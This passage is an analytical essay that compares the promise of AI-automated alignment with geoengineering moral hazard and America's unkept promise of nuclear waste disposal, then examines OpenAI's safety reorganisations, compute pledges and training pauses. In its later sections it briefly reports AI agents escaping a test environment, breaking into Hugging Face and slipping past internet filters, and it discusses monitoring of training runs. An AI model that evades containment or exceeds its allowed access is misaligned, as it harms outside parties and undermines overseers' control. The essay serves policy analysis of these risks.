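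The equivalent of "doing both" for automated alignment would be a company saying it will use AI for safety research and also keep people in charge. A more informative statement would list the problems people must solve before the AI arrives.

### Expecting other people to relax

People often expect a promised fix to make others less careful. Merk's review of earlier surveys and group discussions found that ordinary people considered the moral hazard argument convincing and feared geoengineering would become an excuse for carrying on as before. One of the studies it cites, *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument*, was a 2013 survey of 610 people in Britain.

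Andrews, Delton and Kline tested whether such expectations affect decisions in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). Groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster, and one player in each group, the "policymaker", controlled geoengineering. In a version they describe in *Climate Games*, four citizens each choose how much to pay towards a target that would prevent the disaster. The policymaker can try geoengineering, which meets the target if it works. If it fails, the citizens lose money and still have to prevent the disaster.

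The citizens in the 2022 experiments did not become less careful, according to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's summary. But the policymakers expected them to become at least somewhat less careful, and Antoan and colleagues report that this discouraged the policymakers from using geoengineering. Groups can therefore lose a useful tool because someone fears a moral hazard that never appears. Something similar may already have happened outside the laboratory. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group whose own American and British experiment found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis, says that political resistance based on the moral hazard argument led Cambridge scientists to postpone a very basic test with a hose and a helium balloon.

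In another game, groups spent more on cutting emissions when they had the option of using geoengineering. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry and his colleagues gave players different interests and let them decide how much to spend and whether to deploy the technology. Players may have spent more to avoid someone else deploying it, since theorists have shown that a credible threat of geoengineering can give self-interested countries a reason to cut emissions. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) then varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were, and again found that the option of using it generally increased cooperation.

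These games are better than surveys at showing what people do when their choices cost money. However, someone who plays a policymaker for a few minutes has no voters to satisfy and faces no industry lobbying. Merk and her colleagues say their results don't rule out policymakers or interest groups using geoengineering as a reason to do less. Those are the people whose caution matters most in the case of AI.

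### How much applies to alignment

The climate experiments suggest that mentioning a technological fix does not always make the public less careful. They also suggest that the wording of a promise about AI would matter. A statement that AI may help with some alignment research resembles the balanced texts, while a statement that AI will solve alignment resembles the text that lowered support for emissions cuts. News reports that leave out a developer's caveats bring the first kind of statement closer to the second.

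It is harder to guess whether people would find automated alignment frightening. Some may find using AI to fix dangerous AI as alarming as spraying acid into the sky. Others may hear only that clever systems are doing safety research, which sounds harmless. The increases in caution that some geoengineering experiments found therefore might not carry over.

The public also stands to gain different things from reassurance about AI than from reassurance about climate change. If geoengineering works, people can hope to avoid higher energy taxes. Most people would not pay directly for safety tests at an AI company, so they have less reason to use a promised fix as an excuse to oppose them. Developers do have such a reason, because a convincing promise could save them a costly delay. An experiment that found no effect on the public would therefore be weak evidence about developers.

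Participants in the climate experiments were also exposed to the promise only briefly, usually reading a page and answering questions within minutes. Developers have been talking about automated alignment since 2022, and people who work in AI hear about it repeatedly from colleagues they trust. Antoan and colleagues warn that an actual geoengineering programme could affect opinion differently from a short text. The same warning applies to AI once automated researchers start producing results that companies can advertise.

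### An experiment on automated alignment

A good experiment would give all participants the same short account of the risks from advanced AI, then randomly assign them to five groups.

| Group | What people read next | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing more | How much precaution people want without any promise |
| 2 | Human researchers are making progress on alignment | Whether any hopeful news reassures people |
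| 3 | AI may do much of the alignment research, but could fail | The effect of a balanced promise, compared with group 2 |
| 4 | AI will solve alignment | The effect of a complete promise, compared with group 3 |
| 5 | AI will check other AI, and people may be unable to tell whether the checks are sound | The effect of a frightening promise, compared with group 3 |

The four texts should be equally long, and the researchers should hide the topic among others, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did. They could ask about compulsory safety testing, public money for alignment research and a pause in frontier development. Participants should also be able to give real money to an AI safety charity. Asking again two weeks later would show whether any effect lasts. The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in support between two groups,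 and about 4,400 in each to have the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

A fall in support would show that the promise made people less cautious, but the fall might be sensible. A paid game in which players know the odds could help test whether it is. The game could reuse the figures from the earlier worked example, where a precaution costs 10 tokens. Players would bear the whole loss from a disaster in some games and only the developer's share in others. Half of the games would also include a promised fix with a 60% chance of working.

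A player who cares only about his own average winnings should spend the 10 tokens in every game except the one with a promised fix and a shared loss. Players who decline to spend in that game alone are showing moral hazard. If they also decline when there is a promised fix but they bear the whole loss themselves, they are relying on the fix more than its odds justify, which would be false reassurance. Some players will spend more to protect the others, and many people find small probabilities hard to judge, so the researchers should compare each game that has a fix with the same game without one.

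Researchers would also need to test people who make such decisions for a living. They could ask legislative staff, safety reviewers and managers at AI companies whether a fictional company should release a model with a known fault. All participants would see the same test results, but half would also read that the company expects its next model to find a fix. The fix would come only after the release, so it would not make the current model any safer at launch. If more people approved the release when told about the expected fix, researchers would have direct evidence that a promise can lower the standard professionals apply to the current model.

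## Nuclear power and the promise of waste disposal

The history of nuclear waste gives some evidence of what happens when a government relies on a promised technology for decades, which an experiment lasting a few minutes can't show. From the late 1950s, American officials let companies run reactors, expecting someone to find a permanent place for the waste later. Nobody has found one, and a series of lawsuits forced officials to explain why they kept expecting it.

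A reactor uses up its fuel rods in about four to six years. The spent rods are hot and dangerously radioactive, so operators put them in deep pools of water beside the reactor and may later move them into dry casks, large containers of steel and concrete. Both are meant as temporary storage. For permanent disposal, experts favour a geologic repository, a set of tunnels deep in stable rock.

### Waste as a job for later

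In 1948 a board of outside experts warned the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the US nuclear programme, that its waste practices would create "the gravest of problems" in the long run. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired the AEC's General Advisory Committee, dismissed waste disposal as "unimportant". According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 11*, the AEC then hired a sanitary engineer, who hired another, and for many years the two were its entire sanitary engineering staff. In 1955 the chemist Glenn Seaborg, a future AEC chairman, said that waste might limit the growth of nuclear power, but that these problems "will be solved".

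Two years later, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report on Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land* gave the AEC some grounds for optimism. Its committee of geologists and geophysicists judged that many American sites could hold waste safely and that salt deposits looked most promising. But the committee also wrote that most of the research needed to establish feasibility had "not yet been done".

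Few people wanted to work on nuclear waste. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's first general manager, recalled in *Nuclear energy* (1979) that chemists and engineers found it messy and unglamorous, and that nobody could build a career on it. Bacher (1980), in *A time to find solutions*, agreed that waste had needed far more attention than it got. Wilson's explanation concerns rewards, so it doesn't prove that people neglected waste because they expected a solution. But that expectation may have reduced the rewards, since people get little credit for solving a problem that everyone expects to be easy.

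The AEC asked for outside advice again in 1966 but didn't publish the critical report it received. Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission* describes how Senator Frank Church of Idaho obtained what he called the suppressed report and put it in the *Congressional Record*.

### The salt mine at Lyons

The AEC first tried to keep its promise at an abandoned salt mine under the town of Lyons, Kansas. Between 1965 and 1968, researchers lowered radioactive fuel into holes in the mine's floor, about 1,000 feet underground, to see how salt responded to heat and radiation. They concluded that they had resolved most of the major technical problems. *An "Atomic Garbage Dump" for Kansas* (Walker, 2006) describes how the AEC used that result. Walker was the official historian of the agency that succeeded the AEC as regulator, so he had little reason to be harsh toward the AEC.

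By 1970 the AEC was in a hurry because it had promised Church that it would move waste out of Idaho, and utilities had been ordering many more reactors than expected. In June it announced Lyons as its tentative choice. On the same day, elsewhere in Kansas, scientists, including an expert panel, were still discussing whether the site was suitable.

One member of that panel was William Hambleton, who directed the Kansas Geological Survey. He was open to the project but wanted to know more about this particular mine, including how heat would spread through the salt and whether old oil and gas wells could let water in. He also complained that the AEC had no plan for getting the waste out if the site proved unsuitable. He told Congress that the AEC thought it could engineer any problems away "when and if they appear". His survey believed that "safety should be designed and engineered into the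 project before it is undertaken".

In 1971 a salt company supplied the decisive evidence against the site. The entrance to its working mine was only about 1,800 feet from the entrance to the mine the AEC planned to use. In 1965 the company had pumped about 170,000 gallons of water into a well near Lyons, and it did not know where the water went. A salt repository has to stay dry, and Hambleton compared the site to Swiss cheese. By early 1972 the AEC had nearly abandoned the site, and it soon shifted its emphasis to storing waste above ground.

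Walker concludes that the AEC "offered disputable assurances and pressed ahead" when it should have investigated. Unlike its earlier neglect, the AEC's carelessness at Lyons came from trying to keep its promise, which had become a requirement in the way van Lente describes.

### How confidence became enough for a licence

Licensing continued after the Lyons project failed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that permanent disposal would be safe. The NRC refused in 1977. It said it didn't need proof as long as it could be "reasonably confident" that disposal would be possible when needed, and it pointed to a federal programme with the goal of opening a repository in 1985.

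The NRDC sued and lost in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Second Circuit, 1978). The judges found that Congress had known since at least 1959 that no permanent solution for nuclear waste existed and had let licensing go ahead anyway. They wrote that no commercial reactors would be operating if the law had required proof of one first.

The next case was about reactors that were running out of room for spent fuel. Their designers had expected operators to ship the fuel away once it had cooled, so they made the storage pools small. Vermont Yankee's pool held 600 fuel assemblies, and the plant would have had to close in August 1978 without permission to store 2,000. An NRC appeal board allowed the change without considering what would happen if the fuel never left the site.

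The appeal board had presumed that a repository would open in time because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had said so when it turned down the Natural Resources Defense Council. The NRC had relied on the federal programme, and no hearing had ever tested its confidence, yet Congress was relying on the NRC. In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the D.C. Circuit sent the question back to the NRC. It asked the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance that storage away from the plants would be available by 2007–09, when the licences expired, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

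But they left the licences in force because suspending them would have shut the plants. A few months later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979) turned down another request from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) to halt licensing. In the proceedings that followed, the NRDC argued that the NRC's confidence had to have "a basis in fact".

Before the NRC finished, Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982. Utilities would pay a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, and the Department of Energy would take their spent fuel by 1998. The Senate's earlier version of the bill had the same 1998 deadline, and according to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 12*, none of the dates in that version was remotely realistic. But that summer the NRC's chairman had said that passing the bill would "very much" increase the confidence of several commissioners.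 Congress had therefore supported one promise largely by making another, since a deadline is weak evidence that anyone will meet it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Rulemaking on the Storage and Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (1984), known as the Waste Confidence Decision, declared reasonable assurance on five points:

1. Safe disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible.
2. A repository would be available by 2007–09, the same years the court had asked about.
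3. Operators would manage the waste safely until then.
4. Spent fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after its licence expired.
5. More storage would be available if anyone needed it.

The NRC applied these findings to every plant, so opponents of a particular reactor could not reopen the question during its licensing. The NRC repeatedly pushed back the date by which it expected a repository to be available.

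| Year of forecast | Who made it | When a repository would open | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | AEC, for Lyons | 1975, if studies went well | 5 |
| 1977 | Federal energy agency | 1985 | 8 |
| 1982 | Congress | 1998 | 16 |
| 1984 | NRC | 2007–09 | 23–25 |
| 1990 | NRC | By 2025 | Up to 35 |
| 2010 | NRC | "When necessary" | No date |

These forecasts came from different bodies, and the NRC's later ones were outer limits more than schedules. Even so, the forecast wait for a repository grew over 20 years from 5 years to as many as 35.

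Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 version and won in the D.C. Circuit (*State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2012). The judges doubted that anyone would build a repository, but they didn't need to settle that. Environmental law required the NRC to consider both how likely a failure was and how bad it would be. The NRC could skip the consequences only if failure was "remote and speculative", and "reasonable assurance" of success fell well short of showing that. If a repository had a 90% chance of opening in time, for example, many people would call that reasonable assurance, yet there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the waste stayed at the plants permanently. The NRC had never assessed that outcome, and the judges remarked that it apparently had no long-term plan "other than hoping for a geologic repository".

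The NRC responded by suspending final decisions on reactor licences that depended on the rule, as the National Law Review's *Nuclear Regulator Announces Temporary Suspension of Licensing Decisions* (2012) reported. In 2014 it issued a replacement, the Continued Storage rule, and resumed licensing. This time it assessed what would happen if fuel stayed in storage for 60 years after a reactor's licence ended, for a further century, or indefinitely.

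In 2016, the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule but noted that the country still lacked a permanent solution. According to Midpage's summary of *New York v. U.S*, the judges accepted the NRC's assumptions that operators would empty the pools within 60 years and replace the casks every 100 years, and that institutions would look after the waste in perpetuity. The NRC no longer has to predict when a repository will open, but it has to assume that there will always be competent institutions to look after the waste.

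### The waste today

American plants now hold more than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel and add about 2,000 tonnes a year. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site for storing it. In 2002 the plan was still to start storing waste there in 2010, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Kansas nearly was waste site*. In 2010 the Department of Energy instead moved to withdraw its licence application.

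After the government missed its 1998 deadline to start collecting spent fuel, utilities sued for breach of contract. The government has since paid them more than $10 billion for the cost of storing the fuel, and it expects to pay tens of billions more. The money comes from a general Treasury fund for legal judgments, so the delay does not reduce the Department of Energy's budget. The department stopped charging the disposal fee in 2014, after a court found that it could no longer justify the amount.

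The government is again planning to expand nuclear power without a repository. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up reactor licensing and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. The next month the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a private temporary storage site in Texas, ruling that the challengers had no right to sue. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host nuclear campuses that could reprocess fuel and dispose of waste.

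### Places that wanted an answer first

In 1976, California took the opposite approach and barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, accepting that it addressed economic risk and left radiation safety to the NRC. The state commission has never made that finding, and no reactor subject to the law has been built in the state.

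Sweden's Stipulation Act of 1977 required the owner of a new reactor to show, before loading fuel, how and where to dispose of the reactor's waste with complete safety. The owner could plan to bury the spent fuel directly or to have it reprocessed and bury what remained.

The Swedish utilities set up a joint research project almost at once and published their first disposal plan within about a year. The government found the geological evidence inadequate and asked for more drilling, then let the first reactors start in 1979. By 1983 the project had produced the design that Sweden still plans to use, in which copper canisters sit in clay about 500 metres down in hard rock. Construction of the repository at Forsmark began in January 2025.

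Finland adopted the Swedish design and has got further with it. In 1983 its government planned to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal in about 2020. Parliament approved the site at Olkiluoto in 2001, after the local council, which had a veto, gave its consent. Posiva, which the utilities own, then dug the Onkalo repository there. It applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021 and began a trial run without real spent fuel in 2024. The regulator's review took longer than planned, so Finland missed its 2020 target by some years, a much shorter delay than the decades-long one in the United States.

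California's law worked as a ban and Sweden's did not, probably because a Californian utility had to wait for the federal government to meet the condition, while a Swedish utility could get its licence by doing research. The Swedish utility also had an expensive reactor standing idle until it did. Still, although the Swedish Act produced a convincing plan, Sweden has yet to bury any spent fuel almost half a century later. Sweden and Finland also have less waste than the United States, and had communities willing to take it, so the Act doesn't account for all of Sweden's progress.

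### Whether the promise caused the expansion

The nuclear industry may not have needed the promise of permanent disposal, even though the Second Circuit remarked that a rule requiring proof of it would have left the country without commercial reactors. Congress could have allowed reactors on the basis of temporary storage alone. At hearings in 1959, the congressman in charge said openly that nobody had found a permanent solution, and Congress went ahead.

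Orders for reactors also rose and fell for other reasons. They boomed in the late 1960s, then collapsed with a weak economy, high interest rates, construction problems and political opposition. By 1982 utilities had cancelled 77 reactors, though the official promise of disposal had remained in place throughout. California's moratorium is poor evidence of what would have happened without that promise, because utilities in other states stopped ordering reactors too. Sweden tested its promise before loading fuel and still got all 12 reactors it had planned.

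The period after the 2012 ruling is the nearest thing to an experiment. Licensing stopped when judges struck down the finding that a repository would become available, and it resumed two years later when the NRC offered a different answer on waste. Regulators evidently needed some answer, but it didn't have to be the promise of a repository. That promise mostly helped officials justify an expansion that had other causes.

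### Whether waiting did harm

Storage at the plants has largely worked. The NRC was right in 1977 that operators could keep spent fuel safe for the time being, and the country got decades of electricity that it would have lost by waiting for a repository. Storing the fuel at the plants was also safer than the AEC's plan for Lyons. Had the AEC met its 1975 target, it would have buried waste in a mine that water could probably reach. The pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights goes further in *"Waste issue" is part of antinuclear movement strategy of constipation*, which treats the whole problem as a tactic that opponents have used to block the industry.

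The worst damage came from the weapons programme, where officials had the same attitude and stored the waste less safely. At Hanford, in Washington state, officials insisted for years that the underground tanks would not leak. An estimated 67 of them did, and some of the waste reached the groundwater. Commercial fuel has caused nothing comparable. But operators have packed their pools more tightly than the designers intended, and NRC studies found that past leaks had affected groundwater or could do so.

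Most of the harm from commercial waste has therefore been financial and has fallen on taxpayers. In a law-journal article, Huygen argued that the utilities' reasons for wanting the government to take the fuel had always been financial, since the NRC thought it could stay at the plants for another century. People not yet born may also pay. One industry executive offered the journalist Mark Hertsgaard a reassurance that comes close to defining moral hazard, saying that neither environmentalists nor their descendants would be around when anything could go wrong.

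### What carries over to alignment

Waiting did little harm because spent fuel stays where people put it. If a cask deteriorates, workers can move the fuel to another one. The equivalent in AI would be to finish a powerful model and keep it locked away until someone knew how to align it. Storing the model would be easy, but its owner would give up large profits while rivals caught up. Storing spent fuel doesn't put a company at that disadvantage. Researchers would also need to run the model to study it, and OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment. If a misaligned superintelligence escaped, people might have no way to contain it again.

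Nuclear regulators also had time to wait for a disposal solution. Placing spent fuel racks closer together gave Vermont Yankee enough storage until 1987, and the NRC later found that fuel could stay at plants for 30 years after a licence ended, then extended that to 60. AI developers may have much less time, as OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The American waste repository is already 28 years late. An alignment method that arrived that long after the system it was meant for would be useless.

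The people whom an AI failure would harm are also in a weaker position than the utilities were. Utilities had contracts, so they could sue when the government broke its promise. The public has no such contract with AI developers, and compensation would mean little after a catastrophe. AI developers also pay no fee towards alignment comparable to the one nuclear customers paid towards disposal with every kilowatt-hour.

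The promise of nuclear waste disposal was in one way much stronger than the promise that AI will solve alignment, because geologists had a plausible method by 1957 and nobody has an equally plausible method for aligning superintelligence. Walker's *The Road to Yucca Mountain* describes later obstacles to disposal that were political as well as technical. An alignment method doesn't need a county willing to host it, so the delays at Lyons and Yucca Mountain are a poor guide to how long alignment will take.

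The remedies from nuclear power may transfer to AI better than the forecasts do. A government could copy Sweden and let a developer run a more capable model only after the developer has shown how it would keep that model under control. Requiring this beforehand matters because the judges in 1979 were unwilling to close plants that were already running, and officials may be just as unwilling to withdraw an AI system that millions of people use. A government could also adopt the rule from the 2012 case, so that any developer whose safety case relied on a later AI to fix a problem would have to explain what would happen if the fix never came. This would impose little burden and wouldn't require anyone to predict whether automated alignment will work.

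The Swedish condition would be harder to apply to AI. Engineers can measure how fast copper corrodes and how water moves through rock, then estimate how long a canister will last. Researchers have no comparable way to estimate what a superintelligence would do with real power. If a regulator insisted on proof, the condition would amount to a ban, like California's, until someone invented a test. If the regulator settled for reasonable assurance, developers could meet the condition with the kind of confidence the NRC had in 1984.

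## Whether AI companies shifted effort away from present safety work

Unlike nuclear regulators, who had to defend their confidence in court, AI companies seldom have to explain why they move staff or computing power away from safety. Outsiders usually have to infer the reason from what a company cut and what it kept. A company counting on automated alignment would make different cuts from one racing a rival.

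| Main cause | What the company would cut first | What it would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Counting on automated alignment | Safety work that a later AI could redo | The team building the automated researcher |
| Competition | Anything that delays the next model | Research that makes models more capable |
| Product pressure | Research with no customer in sight | Safety work that customers notice |
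| Internal conflict | Teams whose leaders have lost influence | Teams close to the winners |

Several causes can act together, and most of the public evidence concerns one company, OpenAI.

### The compute pledge

When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged the team a fifth of the compute the company had secured to date, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to this. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

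The same source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The New Yorker later reported, citing four people who worked on or closely with the team, that its share was 1–2% of the company's compute. In the article, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes, a researcher adds that most of this compute was on the oldest chips. The team believed OpenAI was saving better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

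Under the middle interpretation, the team should have had 5% of the July 2023 total in its first year. If OpenAI's compute had doubled by then, that would have been 2.5% of the new total, still more than the team got. Only the third interpretation fits the reported figures, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, long before any large fourth-year allocation. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

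Leike resigned that month, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he also said that the team had too little say over the company's work and that disagreements had reached a "breaking point". OpenAI then moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other jobs.

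Internal conflict made the chip shortage worse. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman, who returned within days after the staff rebelled. Sutskever never came back to work, and Kahn's sources said he was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Five of them said the shortage worsened after the failed firing. Another said it had existed from the start. If so, the conflict only aggravated the shortage, and product pressure is more likely to have caused it.

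Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by saying that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They described putting more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. By their account, OpenAI moved effort from the automated researcher to present safety work, the opposite of what moral hazard would lead one to expect. Pressure to release products explains the shift better, because a company has to test what it is about to sell.

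The pledge seems to have kept some researchers at OpenAI. Leike told The New Yorker it was "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, researchers who might have left stayed because they expected the company to fund their work. This is better evidence that the pledge shielded OpenAI from criticism than that it made managers complacent, since the managers who refused the chips could have done so without expecting automated alignment to work. It is hard to say whether the pledge made OpenAI less careful. If those researchers had resigned in 2023, the company would have lost their work sooner, but the public might have heard their complaints earlier.

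### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI has broken up three safety teams, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026): first Superalignment, then AGI Readiness, then Preparedness. OpenAI denies having disbanded Preparedness.

In another closure, OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team in early 2026 and gave the seven members other work. Despite the team's name, this is poor evidence of a retreat from alignment research. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* explains that OpenAI had created the team to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone.

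OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams in July 2026 affected far more of its safety work. Chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice-president of research and safety. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them more often. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left. According to TNW, the merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

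Chen's explanation points to the speed of development, which competition and product pressure encourage. The merger could help safety staff catch problems earlier, because they would work alongside the people training the models. It could also make safety staff easier to overrule, because their manager is now responsible for research progress too.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, at the end of July. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff.

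TNW makes a fair case for both a central safety team and specialists inside the engineering teams. Regulators and staff could hold a central team responsible for overall safety, but people may also file warnings with it and forget them, whereas embedded specialists can act on what they find. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public, a reason unrelated to automated alignment.

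One transfer at OpenAI looks more like a shift away from present safety work. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the company's Preparedness work on today's catastrophic risks since February, moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself, which is mostly a future problem. However, he is one person, and his new subject includes the dangers of self-improvement as well as its possible uses.

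Other safety leaders left too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the head of ethics, the chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. Within about a month the company also lost its chief revenue officer and its former chief operating officer, so the departures were not limited to safety. Altman gave a more personal explanation for the earlier departures of safety researchers, telling The New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Such a difference in outlook could lead people to leave whether or not anyone expected AI to solve alignment.

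### Staff, compute and outside grades

The leading developers do not appear to publish how many people work on safety, or what share of their compute and budgets goes to it. The reported figures for Superalignment are for a team that no longer exists.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the best recent number, estimating that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to training it. Because the estimate is a share of monitored inference only, it differs from the 20% that OpenAI pledged in 2023. If monitored inference made up a quarter of OpenAI's total compute use, for example, monitoring it would take compute equal to 5% of the total. The estimate also leaves out alignment research.

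Cotra noted in 2025 that no company had said what share of its AI labour it would redirect to safety. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that the industry must focus its increasingly automated research on new alignment and monitoring methods, but he did not give a share either. Without that figure, readers could misjudge how much effort a company puts into safety, even with a full list of its safety staff.

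Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 other researchers, so safety makes up 10% of its research labour. It then gives each safety researcher AI agents that do the work of one extra person, and gives each of the other researchers agents that do the work of five extra people. Safety labour doubles to the equivalent of 200 researchers, but other research labour grows to the equivalent of 5,400. Safety's share falls to less than 4% without anyone changing jobs, and the company can truthfully say that it has doubled its safety effort.

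Outside graders have to rely mostly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. One category, existential safety, covers efforts to prevent catastrophes such as losing control of very capable AI. The Future of Life Institute gave five of the best-known developers these grades:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
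|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |

The panel gave the companies some credit for interpretability research and for reading models' written reasoning, but objected that "detection is not prevention". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so the panel had less information about it. The low grades are useful evidence that worried experts find current preparations inadequate, but weak evidence of a shift in effort, because the index mostly measures policies and disclosures and does not establish why a company scored badly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3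 June, before OpenAI's July merger and its later pauses.

### Weaker promises to pause

In the index's clearest example of a retreat, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The institute urges the company to reverse this "walk-back".

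Some of the four companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. If each company promises to stop only once its rivals have stopped, none of them ever has to stop. Favaro and Clark have doubts about pausing alone for similar reasons.

Competition is therefore the best-supported explanation for the weaker pledges. It had affected schedules before. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman planned to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases in response to an impressive model from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, though this doesn't show that OpenAI skipped any tests. Executives who expected an automated researcher to catch up on alignment might also have found the old pledges needlessly strict. The index doesn't report any company giving that reason, but companies would have been reluctant to put it in a safety policy.

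People inside Anthropic have also blamed the race. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

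Hubinger's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's alignment staff have relaxed because they expect AI to finish solving alignment. It is weaker evidence about the executives who set the budget, who may be more confident than the staff if MacKenzie's certainty trough applies to them.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed its model development twice in 2026, at considerable cost. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller tests and gathered more evidence of alignment.

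OpenAI gave two main reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reached that level. But the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders reject its safety advisers' recommendations, so it did not guarantee a pause.

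OpenAI also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. It had not previously monitored every training run in which a model could use tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule it out within 30 minutes, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure computers first, while a significant amount of other work on Astra stayed paused.

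In the same document, OpenAI predicts that AI models will soon do most security work, including defence against other models. The company still accepted an expensive delay, which counts against any simple claim that expecting such help makes developers careless. But an actual break-in prompted the delay, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would have stopped for longer if it had expected less help from AI.

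Competitors did not follow. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might warrant such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If Anthropic is wrong, its statement is false reassurance, but based on confidence in present safeguards rather than a promise about future AI. Axios also reports that both companies were still moving ahead, and that Altman had admitted to "various degrees of misalignment" in OpenAI's unreleased models.

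OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that on 20 September an internal research model found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

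OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star". It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes reviews that OpenAI had introduced by November, which take place before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These reviews add work now, though outsiders can't yet judge how often they will stop a model.

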